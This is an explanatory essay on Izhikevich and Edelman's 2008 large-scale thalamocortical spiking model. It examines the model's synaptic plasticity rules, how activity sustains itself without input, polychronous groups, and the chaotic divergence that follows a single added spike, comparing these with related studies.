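Each spike in the sending cell multiplies *x* by *p*. This weakens the synapse if *p* is less than 1 (depression) and strengthens it if *p* is greater than 1 (facilitation). Izhikevich and Edelman use different values of *p* and *τ<sub>x</sub>* for different types of synapse.

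Take *p* = 0.6 and *τ<sub>x</sub>* = 150 milliseconds as an illustration, with the sending cell firing every 50 milliseconds. The first spike finds the synapse at full strength and cuts *x* to 0.6. By the next spike *x* has recovered to 1 − 0.4e<sup>−50/150</sup> ≈ 0.71. The third spike finds it at 0.59 and the fourth at 0.54, and the value just before each spike eventually settles at about 0.50. With *p* = 1.2 instead, the synapse ends up at about twice its normal strength. If the spikes are *T* milliseconds apart, the final value is

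*x*<sub>final</sub> = (1 − *q*)/(1 − *pq*), where *q* = e<sup>−*T*/*τ<sub>x</sub>*</sup>

The formula works only if *pq* is less than 1. In the facilitating example, *pq* exceeds 1 when the sending cell fires more than about 37 times a second. Under the published rule, *x* then grows without limit, which can't happen in a real synapse. The problem probably matters little for the model's pyramidal cells, which typically fire two or three times a second.

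The biology involves at least two processes. According to the documentation for CARLsim, a simulator for spiking networks, depression occurs because the sending cell runs short of transmitter, and facilitation occurs because calcium enters the axon terminal and makes release more likely. Izhikevich and Edelman combined these processes in one variable to save computation. As a result, a synapse in the model can't first facilitate and then depress during a steady train of spikes.

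### Learning in the dendrites

Long-term changes in synaptic strength follow STDP. In the usual form of STDP, a synapse gets stronger if the sending cell fires shortly before the receiving cell, and weaker if the order is reversed. Izhikevich and Edelman instead compare the timing of the sending cell's spike with that of the spike in the dendritic compartment that contains the synapse. Dendritic spikes often die out before they reach the cell body, so a synapse can change even when the receiving cell doesn't fire. A few inputs that repeatedly trigger a local spike together can strengthen one another in this way. STDP applies only to excitatory synapses, and the model keeps the long-term strength of all GABA synapses fixed.

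The change doesn't happen at once. Izhikevich and Edelman took their equations from a 2007 paper by Izhikevich on how a brain could learn from a reward that comes after a delay. *Neuromodulated Synaptic Plasticity on the SpiNNaker Neuromorphic System* restates them. Here *e* stands for the eligibility trace (a temporary record of recent spike timing at the synapse), *D* for the dopamine level and *w* for the strength of the synapse:

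d*e*/d*t* = −*e*/*τ<sub>e</sub>* + STDP(Δ*t*) δ(*t* − *t*<sub>pre/post</sub>)

d*w*/d*t* = *eD*

Δ*t* is the receiving side's spike time minus the sending side's. STDP(Δ*t*) is positive or negative depending on the order of the spikes, and the δ term adds it to the trace at the second spike. The trace then decays with time constant *τ<sub>e</sub>*, and the synapse's strength changes only while there is dopamine. *On computational models of theory of mind and the imitative reinforcement learning* describes the trace as the combined effect of the enzymes involved in plasticity.

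Experiments have found traces that last from one to five seconds in different parts of the brain, according to *Training a spiking neuronal network model of visual-motor cortex*. If a reward arrives two seconds after a pair of spikes, a trace with a time constant of one second has already fallen to 14 percent of its original size, while one with a time constant of five seconds is still at 67 percent.

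Brzosko, Schultz and Paulsen (2015), in *Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine*, found that late dopamine can act on such a trace in the mouse hippocampus, which supports the general idea. However, the dopamine turned a weakening of the synapse into a strengthening, which the equations do not allow. If *e* is negative and *D* is positive, their product is negative, so more dopamine weakens the synapse further. The hippocampus may differ from the cortex here, but the experiment is better evidence that a trace exists than that this equation is correct.

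None of the 2008 results involves a reward, so dopamine probably did little more than set the speed of learning. But if the equations applied in this form, some dopamine must have been present, because no synapse changes when *D* is zero and the network had to learn before it could keep itself active.

### Firing patterns or ionic currents

The main alternative to Izhikevich's neuron goes back to Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who worked out in 1952 how a squid's giant axon produces a spike. Their equation for the voltage has a separate term for each current:

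*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *g*<sub>K</sub>*n*⁴(*V* − *E*<sub>K</sub>) − *g*<sub>Na</sub>*m*³*h*(*V* − *E*<sub>Na</sub>) − *g*<sub>L</sub>(*V* − *E*<sub>L</sub>)

The three currents are potassium, sodium and a leak. Each *g* is a maximum conductance, each *E* is a reversal potential, and *n*, *m* and *h*, each with its own equation, describe how far the channels are open. Later conductance-based models add more currents in the same way. Deleting a current's term from the model predicts what happens when a drug blocks the matching channels, and an experiment can test that prediction. The Izhikevich model can't be tested this way because *u* combines all the slow currents. *Synthetic neuronal datasets for benchmarking directed functional connectivity metrics* describes the model as giving up the biophysical meaning of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations in exchange for equivalent dynamics.

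Izhikevich largely accepts that a model tuned to produce the right spikes doesn't explain why the cell produces them, and he disclaims any suggestion that his "explains the mechanism of generation of any of the firing patterns". But it does keep one kind of mechanism. In the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, *n* + *h* stays close to 0.84 and *m* adjusts almost instantly, so two variables are enough to describe most of the behaviour. Near the resting voltage, the fast part of this two-variable system looks like a parabola, which gives the model its quadratic term. The disappearance of the resting state, calculated above to occur at 51.4 pA, therefore also happens in many conductance-based models. The approximation is worst during the spike. Real spikes begin more abruptly than the model's, which could affect how fast small differences grow in a network.

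Izhikevich and Edelman chose these equations because they wanted the right firing responses and did not need every current to get them. Computing time also mattered, because a network with tens of millions of compartments would have been much slower with several channel equations in each one. In *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, Izhikevich (2004) had compared models by biological plausibility and computing time, with large simulations in mind.

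Izhikevich's other argument, in the 2007 book, seems stronger because faster computers don't weaken it. Nobody knows most of the parameters that a conductance-based model needs. Researchers usually estimate them by averaging over many cells, and the values drift even in a single cell. An error of only 10 mV in the activation voltage of one current can change how a model cell starts to fire. A conductance-based neuron with guessed parameters may therefore have a full set of mechanisms and still respond wrongly.

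Izhikevich tested the simpler model neuron against a recording of the rat motor cortex cell mentioned above, which Niraj Desai and Betsy Walcott had provided. The cell had received a randomly fluctuating input, similar to what a cell receives in a living brain. Given the same input, the model predicted more than 90 percent of the spikes, often to within a millisecond. When the cell received the same input again a few minutes later, its own spikes varied by a comparable amount. This is good evidence that two equations can capture how a cell body responds to input. It is less informative about the cells in the network, because Izhikevich had fitted the parameters to that particular neuron and the current entered through an electrode, bypassing the dendrites.

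Hardware has improved a great deal since 2008. *Fast Simulations of Highly-Connected Spiking Cortical Models Using GPUs* reports simulating a network of a million Izhikevich neurons, with 100 million connections and STDP, on a single graphics card. That network has about a fifth as many synapses as the 2008 model and uses time steps of a full millisecond. But researchers still choose the simple neuron for very large networks. *Hippocampome.org 2.0 is a knowledge base enabling data-driven spiking neural network simulations* describes a project that uses it to simulate the whole rodent hippocampus. The project finds the parameters with evolutionary algorithms, whereas Izhikevich did this largely by hand.

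The objection is stronger when the question is about the currents themselves. *Modeling sleep and wakefulness in the thalamocortical system* (2005) set out to explain how the cortex passes from waking into the slow oscillations of sleep, using thousands of neurons with several explicit currents. With such a model, a researcher can change one current and see whether the network falls into slow waves. Izhikevich and Edelman hoped to study drugs by changing the parameters of their neurons. But a drug that blocks a potassium channel doesn't correspond to any single parameter in their equations, so the simulation couldn't predict its effect on the cells. They would first have to record how the drug changes the firing of each type of cell and refit *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The simulation could then predict the effect on the network.

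## How the model sustains activity without input

Self-sustained activity is firing that continues without external input or injected noise, so every spike results from earlier spikes in the same network. A recording from a few cells can't establish that activity is self-sustained, because neurons driven by external input or noise can also fire irregularly for hours.

The most obvious alternative explanation for a network's activity is an outside stimulus. Modellers usually need a stimulus to start the network, so they test whether activity continues after the stimulus ends. Borges, Protachevicz and colleagues (2018), in *Self-sustained activity of low firing rate in balanced networks*, stimulated 5 percent of the neurons in random networks for 50 milliseconds. They called the activity that followed self-sustained if it persisted and transient if it died out.

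Continuous random input can also keep a network firing. Gewaltig (2013), in *Self-sustained activity, bursts, and variability in recurrent networks*, demonstrated this with a widely used model by Nicolas Brunel, a network of 12,500 neurons. It fired steadily while random spikes arrived from outside, but fell silent when Gewaltig switched them off.

The remaining possibility is pacemaker cells. *The beat goes on* (Häusser, Raman and colleagues, 2004) describes neurons whose own membrane currents keep them firing even when experimenters block all synaptic transmission. A network with enough of these cells never goes silent, but the cells themselves, rather than the connections between them, sustain its activity.

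The 2008 model doesn't depend on pacemakers. When Izhikevich and Edelman started it with no spikes, it stayed silent. So if the network ever falls silent, it stays that way unless input or noise restarts it.

Some authors use "self-sustained" more loosely. Karakaş, Özel and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Self-sustained Neuron Population without External Stimulus*, stimulated 30 of 200 simulated neurons for 200 milliseconds, after which the network fired for 1,800 seconds at an average of about one spike per second per neuron. But the model's synapses also released transmitter at random, without a spike, throughout the run. The simulation can't show whether the network would have stayed active without this random release.

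### Switching off the noise

Izhikevich and Edelman first gave the untrained network a few random "seed" spikes. The firing died out within about a second. Adding more seed spikes, changing the initial strength of the synapses, or enlarging the network to as many as ten million neurons did not help.

Izhikevich and Edelman then added minis (miniature postsynaptic potentials), which are small responses to transmitter that a synapse releases at random without a spike. Real synapses also produce minis, and physiologists think they help keep the cortex active. Each synapse in the model released transmitter this way once per second on average, independently of the rest of the network.

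This rate is low for one synapse, but it adds up to a lot of input for a neuron with almost 500 of them. A full dendritic compartment has 40 synapses, so it receives a mini every 25 milliseconds on average. By a rough calculation, three or more minis arrive within the same 5 milliseconds about once every four seconds, which is enough to trigger a dendritic spike if all the synapses are excitatory and at full strength. The true rate of dendritic spikes must be lower, since some synapses are inhibitory and many are weaker. But an average neuron has about 13 compartments, so minis could plausibly keep the network firing.

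The minis continued for 1,800 seconds of model time while STDP adjusted the excitatory synapses. If Izhikevich and Edelman switched the minis off during this period, the activity subsided, but it took longer to do so the longer the minis had been on. When they switched the minis off at 1,800 seconds, the network kept firing until they ended the run 30 minutes later. Networks of 10,000 neurons or fewer did not sustain their activity this way.

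The activity in the second half hour can't be a fading response to the last few minis. Synaptic currents and short-term plasticity fade within about a second, and the eligibility traces that delay learning last a few seconds at most. After that, the minis could affect the network only through the synaptic strengths and firing pattern they left behind.

The activity therefore continues without noise, but only because earlier noise shaped the network's connections. Half an hour of minis across almost half a billion synapses amounts to nearly 900 billion random releases, and the network could not sustain its activity before them. The later activity is still self-sustained, since a brain's wiring also depends on its history. But calling it "spontaneous" could wrongly suggest that any network with this anatomy would do the same, when activity in the untrained network, which had the same anatomy,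 died out in a second.

### Patterns that can reverberate

Izhikevich and Edelman explain the result by polychronous activity, which is firing that repeats in a fixed time pattern without being simultaneous. The idea comes from Izhikevich (2006), in *Polychronization*, and depends on the delays between neurons. Suppose that one neuron sends a spike along an axon with a delay of 9 milliseconds, and another fires 8 milliseconds later along an axon with a delay of 1 millisecond. Both spikes arrive 9 milliseconds after the first neuron fired. Izhikevich's own example has three neurons, *b*, *c* and *d*, which all send signals to neuron *a*:

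| Sending neuron | Fires at | Delay to *a* | Arrives at |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* | 0 ms | 9 ms | 9 ms |
| *c* | 4 ms | 5 ms | 9 ms |
| *b* | 8 ms | 1 ms | 9 ms |

The three spikes add up, and *a* fires at 10 milliseconds. If the three neurons had fired simultaneously, their spikes would have reached *a* at 1, 5 and 9 milliseconds and had little effect. The same neurons also connect to neuron *e*, with delays of 8 milliseconds from *b*, 5 from *c* and 1 from *d*. To make *e* fire, they have to fire in the opposite order, with *b* at 0, *c* at 3 and *d* at 7 milliseconds.

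A random network contains many such coincidences, but most of the synapses involved are too weak to make the next neuron fire. STDP strengthens synapses whose spikes arrive just before a neuron fires, so when spikes arrive together and make a neuron fire, all of their synapses get stronger. In Izhikevich's version of the rule, the largest weakening is 0.12 and the largest strengthening is 0.10, and both shrink at the same rate as the interval between the spikes grows. A synapse whose spikes are unrelated to the receiving neuron's firing therefore weakens on average and eventually drops to zero. STDP keeps the synapses whose delays happen to match, but it never changes the delays.

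Izhikevich ran this process in a network of 1,000 neurons, with 100 outgoing synapses each and delays of 1 to 20 milliseconds. He then searched the wiring for polychronous groups, which are chains in which a few neurons, firing in the right pattern, would make others fire in sequence. There were none at the start and more than 5,000 after training. The groups had an average of 25 neurons each, and each neuron belonged to 131 groups on average.

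A polychronous group can keep itself active if the last neurons to fire trigger the first ones again. Izhikevich built a toy network of five neurons in which two simultaneous spikes are enough to make any neuron fire. It has 14 polychronous groups, two of which are cyclic, so their activity repeats. But Izhikevich chose the conduction delays to get as many groups as possible, and says that random delays would have produced only one or two.

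The 2008 account extends this to a million neurons. Activity spreads from group to group, and STDP has strengthened enough connections that it never stops. This plausibly requires a minimum network size, because a small network has few groups, and one may finish firing without setting off another.

### Is polychrony the cause?

The 2006 simulations support the first half of this account, that STDP produces polychronous groups. Izhikevich checked this by running the recorded spikes backwards, which preserves the firing rates but reverses the order of firing. The groups' patterns then appeared far less often.

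The evidence that the groups keep the network active is much weaker. Most groups in the 1,000-neuron network lasted less than 100 milliseconds. Izhikevich estimated that less than 4 percent of a neuron's spikes were part of any group's activation, and he calls the rest noise. His search probably missed many groups, so the true share may be higher. The published code also gives one randomly chosen neuron a jolt of current every millisecond, or about one jolt per neuron per second. Because this random input never stops, the simulation can't show whether the groups could have kept the network active by themselves.

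Izhikevich and Edelman cite these earlier studies to support the claim about the 2008 model. In the main text of their paper, they do not report how many polychronous groups the new network contains or how many of its spikes belong to them.

This matters because STDP also does something simpler. It makes some synapses strong and leaves many others weak, and Gewaltig found that a small fraction of strong synapses can sustain a network without any learned timing. Gewaltig explains this with a model that Griffith had proposed in 1963. In each time step, a neuron fires if

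*n<sub>E</sub>* − *g* · *n<sub>I</sub>* ≥ *θ*

where *n<sub>E</sub>* and *n<sub>I</sub>* are the numbers of excitatory and inhibitory spikes it has just received, *g* is the strength of inhibition relative to excitation, and *θ* is the number of excitatory spikes needed to make it fire. If every neuron fires with probability *p* in one step, this rule gives the probability for the next step, and repeating the calculation shows whether the activity lasts.

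Gewaltig gave each neuron 1,000 excitatory and 250 inhibitory inputs. With weak synapses, so that *θ* is 100, activity always dies out. This corresponds to Brunel's network, which needs outside input. With strong synapses and a *θ* of 5, there are three possible outcomes:

- If fewer than about 0.06 percent of the neurons are active, too few spikes coincide and the activity dies out.
- Above that level, the activity approaches a stable level of about 11 percent.
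- If more than 50 to 60 percent are active, inhibition is so strong in the next step that the network shuts down.

In simulations of spiking neurons with a few strong synapses, networks of only 1,000 neurons stayed active for minutes after a brief pulse.

The trained 2008 network may be in a similar situation, because three or four strong synapses in one compartment are enough for a dendritic spike. But Izhikevich and Edelman found that activity in the untrained network died out whatever its initial synaptic strength. If strong synapses were enough, activity should have persisted in some of those networks. This suggests that it matters which synapses are strong, as the polychrony account requires. The evidence isn't conclusive, because making every synapse stronger is different from having a few strong ones among many weak ones.

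A fairly simple experiment could distinguish between the two explanations: shuffling the strengths among synapses of the same type in the trained network, then switching off the minis. The network would have as many strong synapses as before, but the pattern of strengths would no longer match the delays. If the network kept firing, polychrony would not be necessary. If it stopped while the unshuffled network continued, Izhikevich and Edelman's explanation would be much more plausible.

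### Thalamocortical networks without learning

Other thalamocortical models can sustain activity without STDP. Destexhe (2009), in *Self-sustained asynchronous irregular states and Up–Down states*, simulated 2,000 cortical and 200 thalamic neurons with random connections, no synaptic delays and fixed synaptic strengths. Destexhe stimulated a few of the neurons for 50 milliseconds, then gave the network no further input or noise. The network kept firing irregularly when adaptation, the slowing of a neuron's firing under steady input, was weak in the excitatory cortical cells. With strong adaptation, the cortex alternated between active and silent periods. The thalamus stayed active during the silences and restarted the cortex each time.

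The thalamus could stay active without input because its cells fire rebound bursts. A moment of strong, synchronised inhibition can stop all firing in most networks, but rebound cells fire new spikes after it. A thalamic network of 20 neurons stayed active in this way for 100 seconds, the longest run Destexhe tried. Adding rebound cells to the cortex also allowed smaller networks to sustain themselves. An isolated cortical network needed 1,800 neurons if none of its excitatory cells could rebound, 300 if 5 percent could, and 100 if 20 percent could.

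So self-sustained activity in a thalamocortical network doesn't generally require learning, delays or 10,000 neurons. The 2008 model also has a thalamus and cortical cells that fire on rebound, though these cells are inhibitory, while those in Destexhe's model are excitatory. Rebound firing may well help keep the 2008 model active, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained network had the same cells and still fell silent.

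Destexhe's small networks sustain themselves easily, but each cell receives few inputs, so each synapse has to be very strong. A single excitatory input raises the voltage of a resting neuron by 11 millivolts. The cortical neurons also fired about 44 times per second in the irregular state. Pyramidal cells in the 2008 model fire two or three times per second, which is much closer to the rate in real cortex.

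Sustaining activity at low firing rates seems to require a large network. Borges and colleagues recorded neurons in slices of rat hippocampus that fired about 1.2 times per second on average, then looked for simulated networks that could sustain themselves at similar rates. They found that each neuron needed many connections, and that networks with so many connections per neuron had to be large for their activity to last. This is another possible explanation for the 10,000-neuron minimum in the 2008 model, one that doesn't involve polychronous groups.

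### Could the activity be a long transient?

Half an hour of firing doesn't prove that a network would fire forever. A simulation without noise can't keep producing new patterns forever, because a computer has a finite number of possible states and the simulation must eventually repeat one or fall silent. The more practical question is how long the activity would typically last and whether there would be any warning before it stopped.

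The model's activity might stop without first declining. *Short-Term Memory Through Persistent Activity* (2014) describes small spiking networks that an evolutionary algorithm selected to stay active for a set time after their input ended. In a network that lasted two seconds, the firing did not gradually decline before it stopped. Steady firing up to the end of the 2008 run is therefore weak evidence that the thalamocortical model would have stayed active much longer.

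Mathematicians have studied this kind of sudden end to activity in simpler networks, whose neurons fire at random with a probability that depends on their voltage. *Metastability in a Stochastic System of Spiking Neurons with Leakage* (2022) proves that in one such model activity always stops in finite time. As the network grows, the distribution of that time, divided by its average, approaches an exponential distribution. *A Quasi-Stationary Approach to Metastability in a System of Spiking Neurons* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion, partly through simulations, for a network whose synapses strengthen briefly with use. That network quickly settles into an almost steady state and stays there until it stops at a random time. *Nonparametric estimation of the jump rate in mean field interacting systems* (2025) summarises earlier proofs that a related network stops quickly if its synapses are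 weak, but only after a "large and unpredictable random time" if they are strong.

If the 2008 network had an exponentially distributed lifetime with mean *τ*, its chance of surviving for a time *t* would be

*P*(survival) = e<sup>−*t*/*τ*</sup>

If the activity had a mean lifetime of one hour, it would survive a 30-minute run 61 percent of the time. With a mean of ten minutes, it would survive 5 percent of the time. One successful 30-minute run is therefore good evidence against a mean lifetime much below ten minutes, but little evidence about whether the mean is an hour, a year or infinite. This is only a rough guide, because without minis the 2008 model has no randomness and the proofs don't apply to it directly.

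Networks without randomness can have long transients too. *Dynamics of Random Neural Networks with Bistable Units* (2014) measured the lifetime of irregular activity in 10,000 trials with different connections and starting states. The average logarithm of the lifetime rose in a straight line with the number of units, *N*, so a typical lifetime grew as

*T* ≈ *T*<sub>0</sub> e<sup>*cN*</sup>

where *T*<sub>0</sub> and *c* depend on the network. *How Chaotic is the Balanced State?* (2013) found the same exponential growth in spiking networks, where the irregular firing eventually gave way to a repeating pattern rather than to silence.

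Suppose, purely for illustration, that activity lasted one second in a network of 10,000 neurons, and that this lifetime grew exponentially, increasing tenfold with each additional 10,000 neurons. Activity would then last about 30 years in a network of 100,000 neurons, and far longer than the current age of the universe in a network of a million. On this view, the 10,000-neuron minimum might be the size at which activity began to last longer than Izhikevich and Edelman's simulation runs.

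Izhikevich and Edelman observed that activity lingered longer after more training, which also suggests that its lifetime grows gradually rather than switching suddenly from temporary to permanent. Continued STDP could also undo the effects of training. They mention switching off only the minis, so STDP presumably went on changing the synapses during the second half hour. In the 2006 network, where STDP was always on, groups constantly formed and disappeared, and only 471 of more than 5,000 survived a full day of model time.

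Destexhe accepts that such activity may be transient but argues that the network still behaves this way over any period that anyone can simulate. This argument seems right for the other 2008 results, which cover periods from less than a second to several minutes. Transience would be a problem only for a claim that the network could keep itself active indefinitely.

The more useful next step would be to repeat the experiment. Izhikevich and Edelman describe only one long run in detail, whereas Borges and colleagues averaged the lifetimes of 1,000 simulations with different starting conditions. Training several networks with different random minis, and measuring how long their activity lasts at several network sizes, would show how reliably half an hour of noise produces a network that stays active without it.

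## What one added spike does to the whole network

The trained network runs without noise, so two runs that start from the same state should match spike for spike. To test how much a single spike matters, Izhikevich and Edelman ran the network twice from the same state, but in one run they made one pyramidal neuron in layer 2/3 of the frontal cortex fire an extra spike. They compared the total electrical activity in the two runs by adding up the local field potentials at every location in the cortex. The two traces looked similar at first, but after a few hundred milliseconds they were completely different.

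The records of individual spikes show that the extra spike caused some neurons to fire when they otherwise wouldn't have and stopped others from firing. These changes caused further changes, until the activity of every neuron in the network was different.

Izhikevich and Edelman found that the altered trace took an average of 400 milliseconds to differ from the original by one standard deviation. Removing a spike had the same effect as adding one, and they found no significant difference between types of neuron or locations. They also tried a smaller disturbance, a single excitatory potential at a cell body. This took longer to spread, and often it had no effect even on the neuron that received it.

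One added spike can change activity across the whole network, even though a single input usually raises the voltage of the next cell body by less than a millivolt. An average neuron in the model has almost 500 outgoing synapses, and a few of the receiving cells will happen to be close to firing. If more than one in 500 receiving cells gains or loses a spike, each change causes more than one further change on average, and the disturbance grows.

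A small input can also change when a neuron fires without changing how often. Malyshev (2013) found this in slices of rat visual cortex, where pyramidal neurons responded to small added currents within about 2.5 milliseconds. Some of the spikes in the response were extra, but others had only moved earlier, from just after the response period, and didn't add to the total. In a network with precise delays, a spike that moves by a few milliseconds may no longer arrive with the same other spikes, so moving it can alter what happens next almost as much as removing it.

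### Sensitive dependence and the Lyapunov exponent

Sensitive dependence is the growth of a tiny difference in starting state into a large difference later. It is the main sign of chaos, in which a system follows fixed rules but is unpredictable in practice, because nobody can know its starting state exactly. (Chaos is different from neural complexity, which concerns how the activity of a system's parts is statistically related.) The usual measure of sensitive dependence is the largest Lyapunov exponent, *λ*. If two copies of a system start a very small distance *δ*(0) apart, the distance between them after a time *t* is roughly

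*δ*(*t*) ≈ *δ*(0) e<sup>*λt*</sup>

If *λ* is positive, small differences grow exponentially and the system is chaotic. If it is negative, they shrink.

For a rough idea of the growth rate in the 2008 network, suppose that the extra spike changes one neuron at the start and that the number of changed neurons grows exponentially to a million in 0.4 seconds. The rate is then

*λ* ≈ ln(1,000,000) / 0.4 s ≈ 35 per second

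At this rate the number of changed neurons doubles every 20 milliseconds.

This isn't the network's Lyapunov exponent, and Izhikevich and Edelman did not present their 400 milliseconds as a way to calculate one. They measured the difference between two summed signals, not the number of changed neurons. Those signals may differ by one standard deviation before every neuron has changed, or only some time afterwards. Exponential growth also has to stop once the difference is large. Two unrelated signals with the same standard deviation *σ* typically differ by about 1.4*σ*, so traces that are one standard deviation apart are already most of the way to being unrelated. The 400 milliseconds therefore probably includes slower growth at the end.

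The estimate is also inconsistent with the effect of network size. Izhikevich and Edelman found that larger networks diverged faster, although they did not study this in detail. At a fixed growth rate of 35 per second, larger networks should diverge more slowly, because a difference would take about 330 milliseconds to reach all the neurons in a network of 100,000 and about 400 milliseconds in a network of a million. Either the growth rate increases with network size, or the summed signal is a poor measure of the number of neurons affected.

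A more basic problem is that the Lyapunov exponent describes the growth of infinitely small differences, and a whole extra spike is a fairly large one. The single excitatory potential is closer to what the definition requires, but Izhikevich and Edelman often saw no effect from it. In a chaotic system, almost any difference should eventually grow, however small. One possible explanation is that the program advances in discrete time steps. If a slightly higher voltage doesn't move the neuron's next spike into a different step, the reset after that spike erases the difference in voltage. Only a small difference in the recovery variable remains, and it fades within tens of milliseconds. The simulation could therefore lose small disturbances that a system with continuous time would amplify.

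The network is probably chaotic, since one added spike changed the state of the whole simulated cortex within half a second. But this test alone doesn't prove chaos, because a network can be stable against very small differences and still take a different course after a larger one.

### How the start of a spike affects the chaos

Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024), in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, calculated Lyapunov exponents exactly for networks of simpler neurons to find out whether chaos depends on how abruptly a spike begins. Their model neuron has a resting voltage, where small disturbances fade, and a threshold, where they grow. The spike onset rapidness, *r*, is the growth rate at the threshold divided by the decay rate at rest. Increasing *r* makes the spike start more sharply but barely changes the behaviour near rest.

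A higher *r* makes each neuron less stable at its threshold. At first this makes the network more chaotic, and the largest Lyapunov exponent rises roughly in proportion to *r*. After a peak, the exponent falls in proportion to 1/*r*, because a neuron with a sharp onset passes through its unstable range very quickly. Few incoming spikes arrive while the neuron is sensitive to them, so a difference has fewer chances to grow. Engelken and colleagues compare this to a camera shutter that opens for a fraction of a second and lets in only a few photons.

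This makes the chaos dense when *r* is low, with many neurons contributing to the growth of differences at any moment. When *r* is high, the chaos is sparse, and the network is nearly stable for long periods between short bursts of strong instability that involve only a few neurons. Engelken and colleagues compared networks with *r* at about 1.3 and 32 and found similar largest Lyapunov exponents, although the chaos was dense in the first network and sparse in the second.

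A network has many Lyapunov exponents, one for each independent direction in which its state can vary, and the sum of the positive ones limits how fast the network generates unpredictability. That sum fell steadily as *r* increased, because far fewer exponents were positive. Firing rates and spike irregularity hardly changed, so a model can match real cortex on both and still have the wrong kind of chaos. The results also held in a layered model of a cortical column with 77,169 neurons and about 285 million synapses.

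The 2008 model's neurons are at the low end of this scale. In the regular-spiking cell, the term *k*(*v* − *v<sub>r</sub>*)(*v* − *v<sub>t</sub>*) has a slope of −14 pA/mV at the resting voltage and +14 pA/mV at the threshold. These slopes are equal in size, so *r* = 1 if we ignore the recovery variable. Engelken and colleagues' equation also reduces to a plain quadratic at *r* = 1. They argue that real cortical neurons have much sharper onsets, which put cortical circuits in the sparse regime.

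If this carries over, Izhikevich and Edelman's network has dense chaos where real cortex has sparse chaos, and it probably generates more unpredictability than a network with realistic spike onsets. The effect of realistic onsets on the 400-millisecond divergence time is harder to predict, because the largest exponent rises before it falls. The 2008 model also has dendrites that produce their own spikes, slow synaptic currents and varied delays, all of which could matter. The obvious way to find out would be to rerun the one-spike test with sharper spikes.

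Engelken and colleagues also show why a one-spike test can mislead. Above a critical value of *r*, their networks stopped being chaotic and very small differences died out. But the possible states fell into separate regions, each leading to its own course of activity, and these regions shrank as *r* approached the critical value from above. An extra spike could plausibly push such a network from one region into another. The runs with and without the spike would then diverge even though the network had no positive Lyapunov exponent. But when excitation was strong enough, the networks remained chaotic at any *r*.

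### The same test in two later models

*Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* reports a similar experiment from 2024. The model represents each of 34 areas in one hemisphere by a square millimetre of cortex with the full density of neurons and synapses. Random input stands in for the rest of the brain, so the researchers ran the model twice with the same random numbers. In one run, they raised the voltage of a single excitatory neuron in layer 4 of the primary visual cortex until it fired.

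The effect of the added spike reached every area in less than 50 milliseconds. The average was 29 milliseconds when synapses between areas were as strong as those within areas, and 25 milliseconds in the version that best fitted human recordings, which had stronger connections between areas. This is close to the fastest spread the wiring allows. A signal can get between any two groups of neurons in at most five steps, and the quickest route takes less than 50 milliseconds, assuming average delays.

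The 2024 and 2008 studies measured divergence differently, so their results don't show that this model diverges eight times faster than the 2008 one. The 2024 researchers counted an area as affected as soon as one of its groups of neurons had one spike more or fewer within a tenth of a millisecond, so a single changed spike was enough in an average area of about 100,000 neurons. Izhikevich and Edelman waited until the summed activity of the whole cortex had changed substantially. The 2024 result shows how fast the earliest effects travel, and the researchers warn that these effects may not be visible in the activity of a whole population.

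Other modellers have treated sensitivity to single spikes as a sign that a model is realistic. *An Embodied Brain Model of the Human Foetus* (Yamada, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulation of a fetus's body in the womb together with a cortex of 2.6 million neurons and 5.3 billion synapses. The researchers took the cortex's long-distance wiring from scans of 15 preterm infants, and left out the cortical layers and the thalamus. Before using the model to study learning, they checked its activity at rest against findings from animals, including low firing rates, irregular firing, a balance of excitation and inhibition, and responsiveness to single spikes. *Fusing autonomy and sociality via embodied emergence and development* (Kuniyoshi, 2019) repeats this list as evidence that the model is valid.

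Responsiveness to single spikes seems the weakest item on the list. Yamada and colleagues tested the effect of one extra spike, but the animal study they cite for it found that a burst of spikes in one cortical neuron can change the state of the whole brain. Passing this test also does little to show that a particular model is right. The 2008, 2016 and 2024 models all respond to a single spike, even though they are wired differently and the later two use much simpler neurons than the 2008 model.

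The fetal model is more informative about self-sustained activity. After 100 milliseconds of random spikes, it stayed active for the 60 seconds that Yamada and colleagues analysed, with no noise or sensory input and with its synapses fixed. They built it with many weak excitatory synapses and a few strong ones. This supports the idea that a large cortical network can sustain its own activity through a few strong synapses, without first having to strengthen them through learning.

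### Whether individual spikes matter

Izhikevich and Edelman offer two interpretations of their result without choosing between them. One is that individual spikes are too volatile to mean anything, so only the statistics of firing matter. The other is that every spike matters, because each one affects the later state of the brain and therefore the details of behaviour.

This is related to an older disagreement about how neurons carry information. In a rate code, the information is in how many spikes a neuron or a group of neurons fires over some period, while in a spike-timing code it depends on exactly when the spikes occur. If tiny disturbances constantly rearrange the spikes, a timing code looks hard to maintain.

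In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) used recordings from living rats to estimate that one extra spike in a neuron of the barrel cortex, which receives signals from the whiskers, produces about 28 additional spikes in the neurons it connects to. If each of those spikes had the same effect, the fourth step would produce more than 600,000 spikes, so a disturbance could in principle spread very quickly. The researchers calculated that this amplification makes voltages vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to any stimulus. To compute reliably despite this noise, the brain would have to use either a rate code or voltage changes large and fast enough to stand out from it. They found that such changes were very rare and concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on a rate code.

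This is good evidence that real cortex amplifies small disturbances, as the model does. The inference that cortex uses a rate code is less secure, partly because the recordings came from anaesthetised animals. A rate code can also be fast. The neurons Malyshev studied changed their combined firing rate within a few milliseconds, so a population could carry precisely timed signals even if nobody could predict which of its neurons would fire.

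Izhikevich and Edelman cite two kinds of experiment to support the view that every spike counts. The first shows that people can detect the stimulation of a single touch fibre from the hand, but such a fibre is outside the cortex and carries a signal that the brain has evolved to notice. In the second, more relevant kind, Houweling and Brecht (2008), in *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, trained rats to respond when a weak current stimulated the barrel cortex, then stimulated single neurons there. The rats responded more often than in trials without stimulation, but the stimulation produced a response in only 5 percent of trials on average. It also added about 14 spikes per trial rather than one, according to Knauer and Stüttgen (2019) in *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks*.

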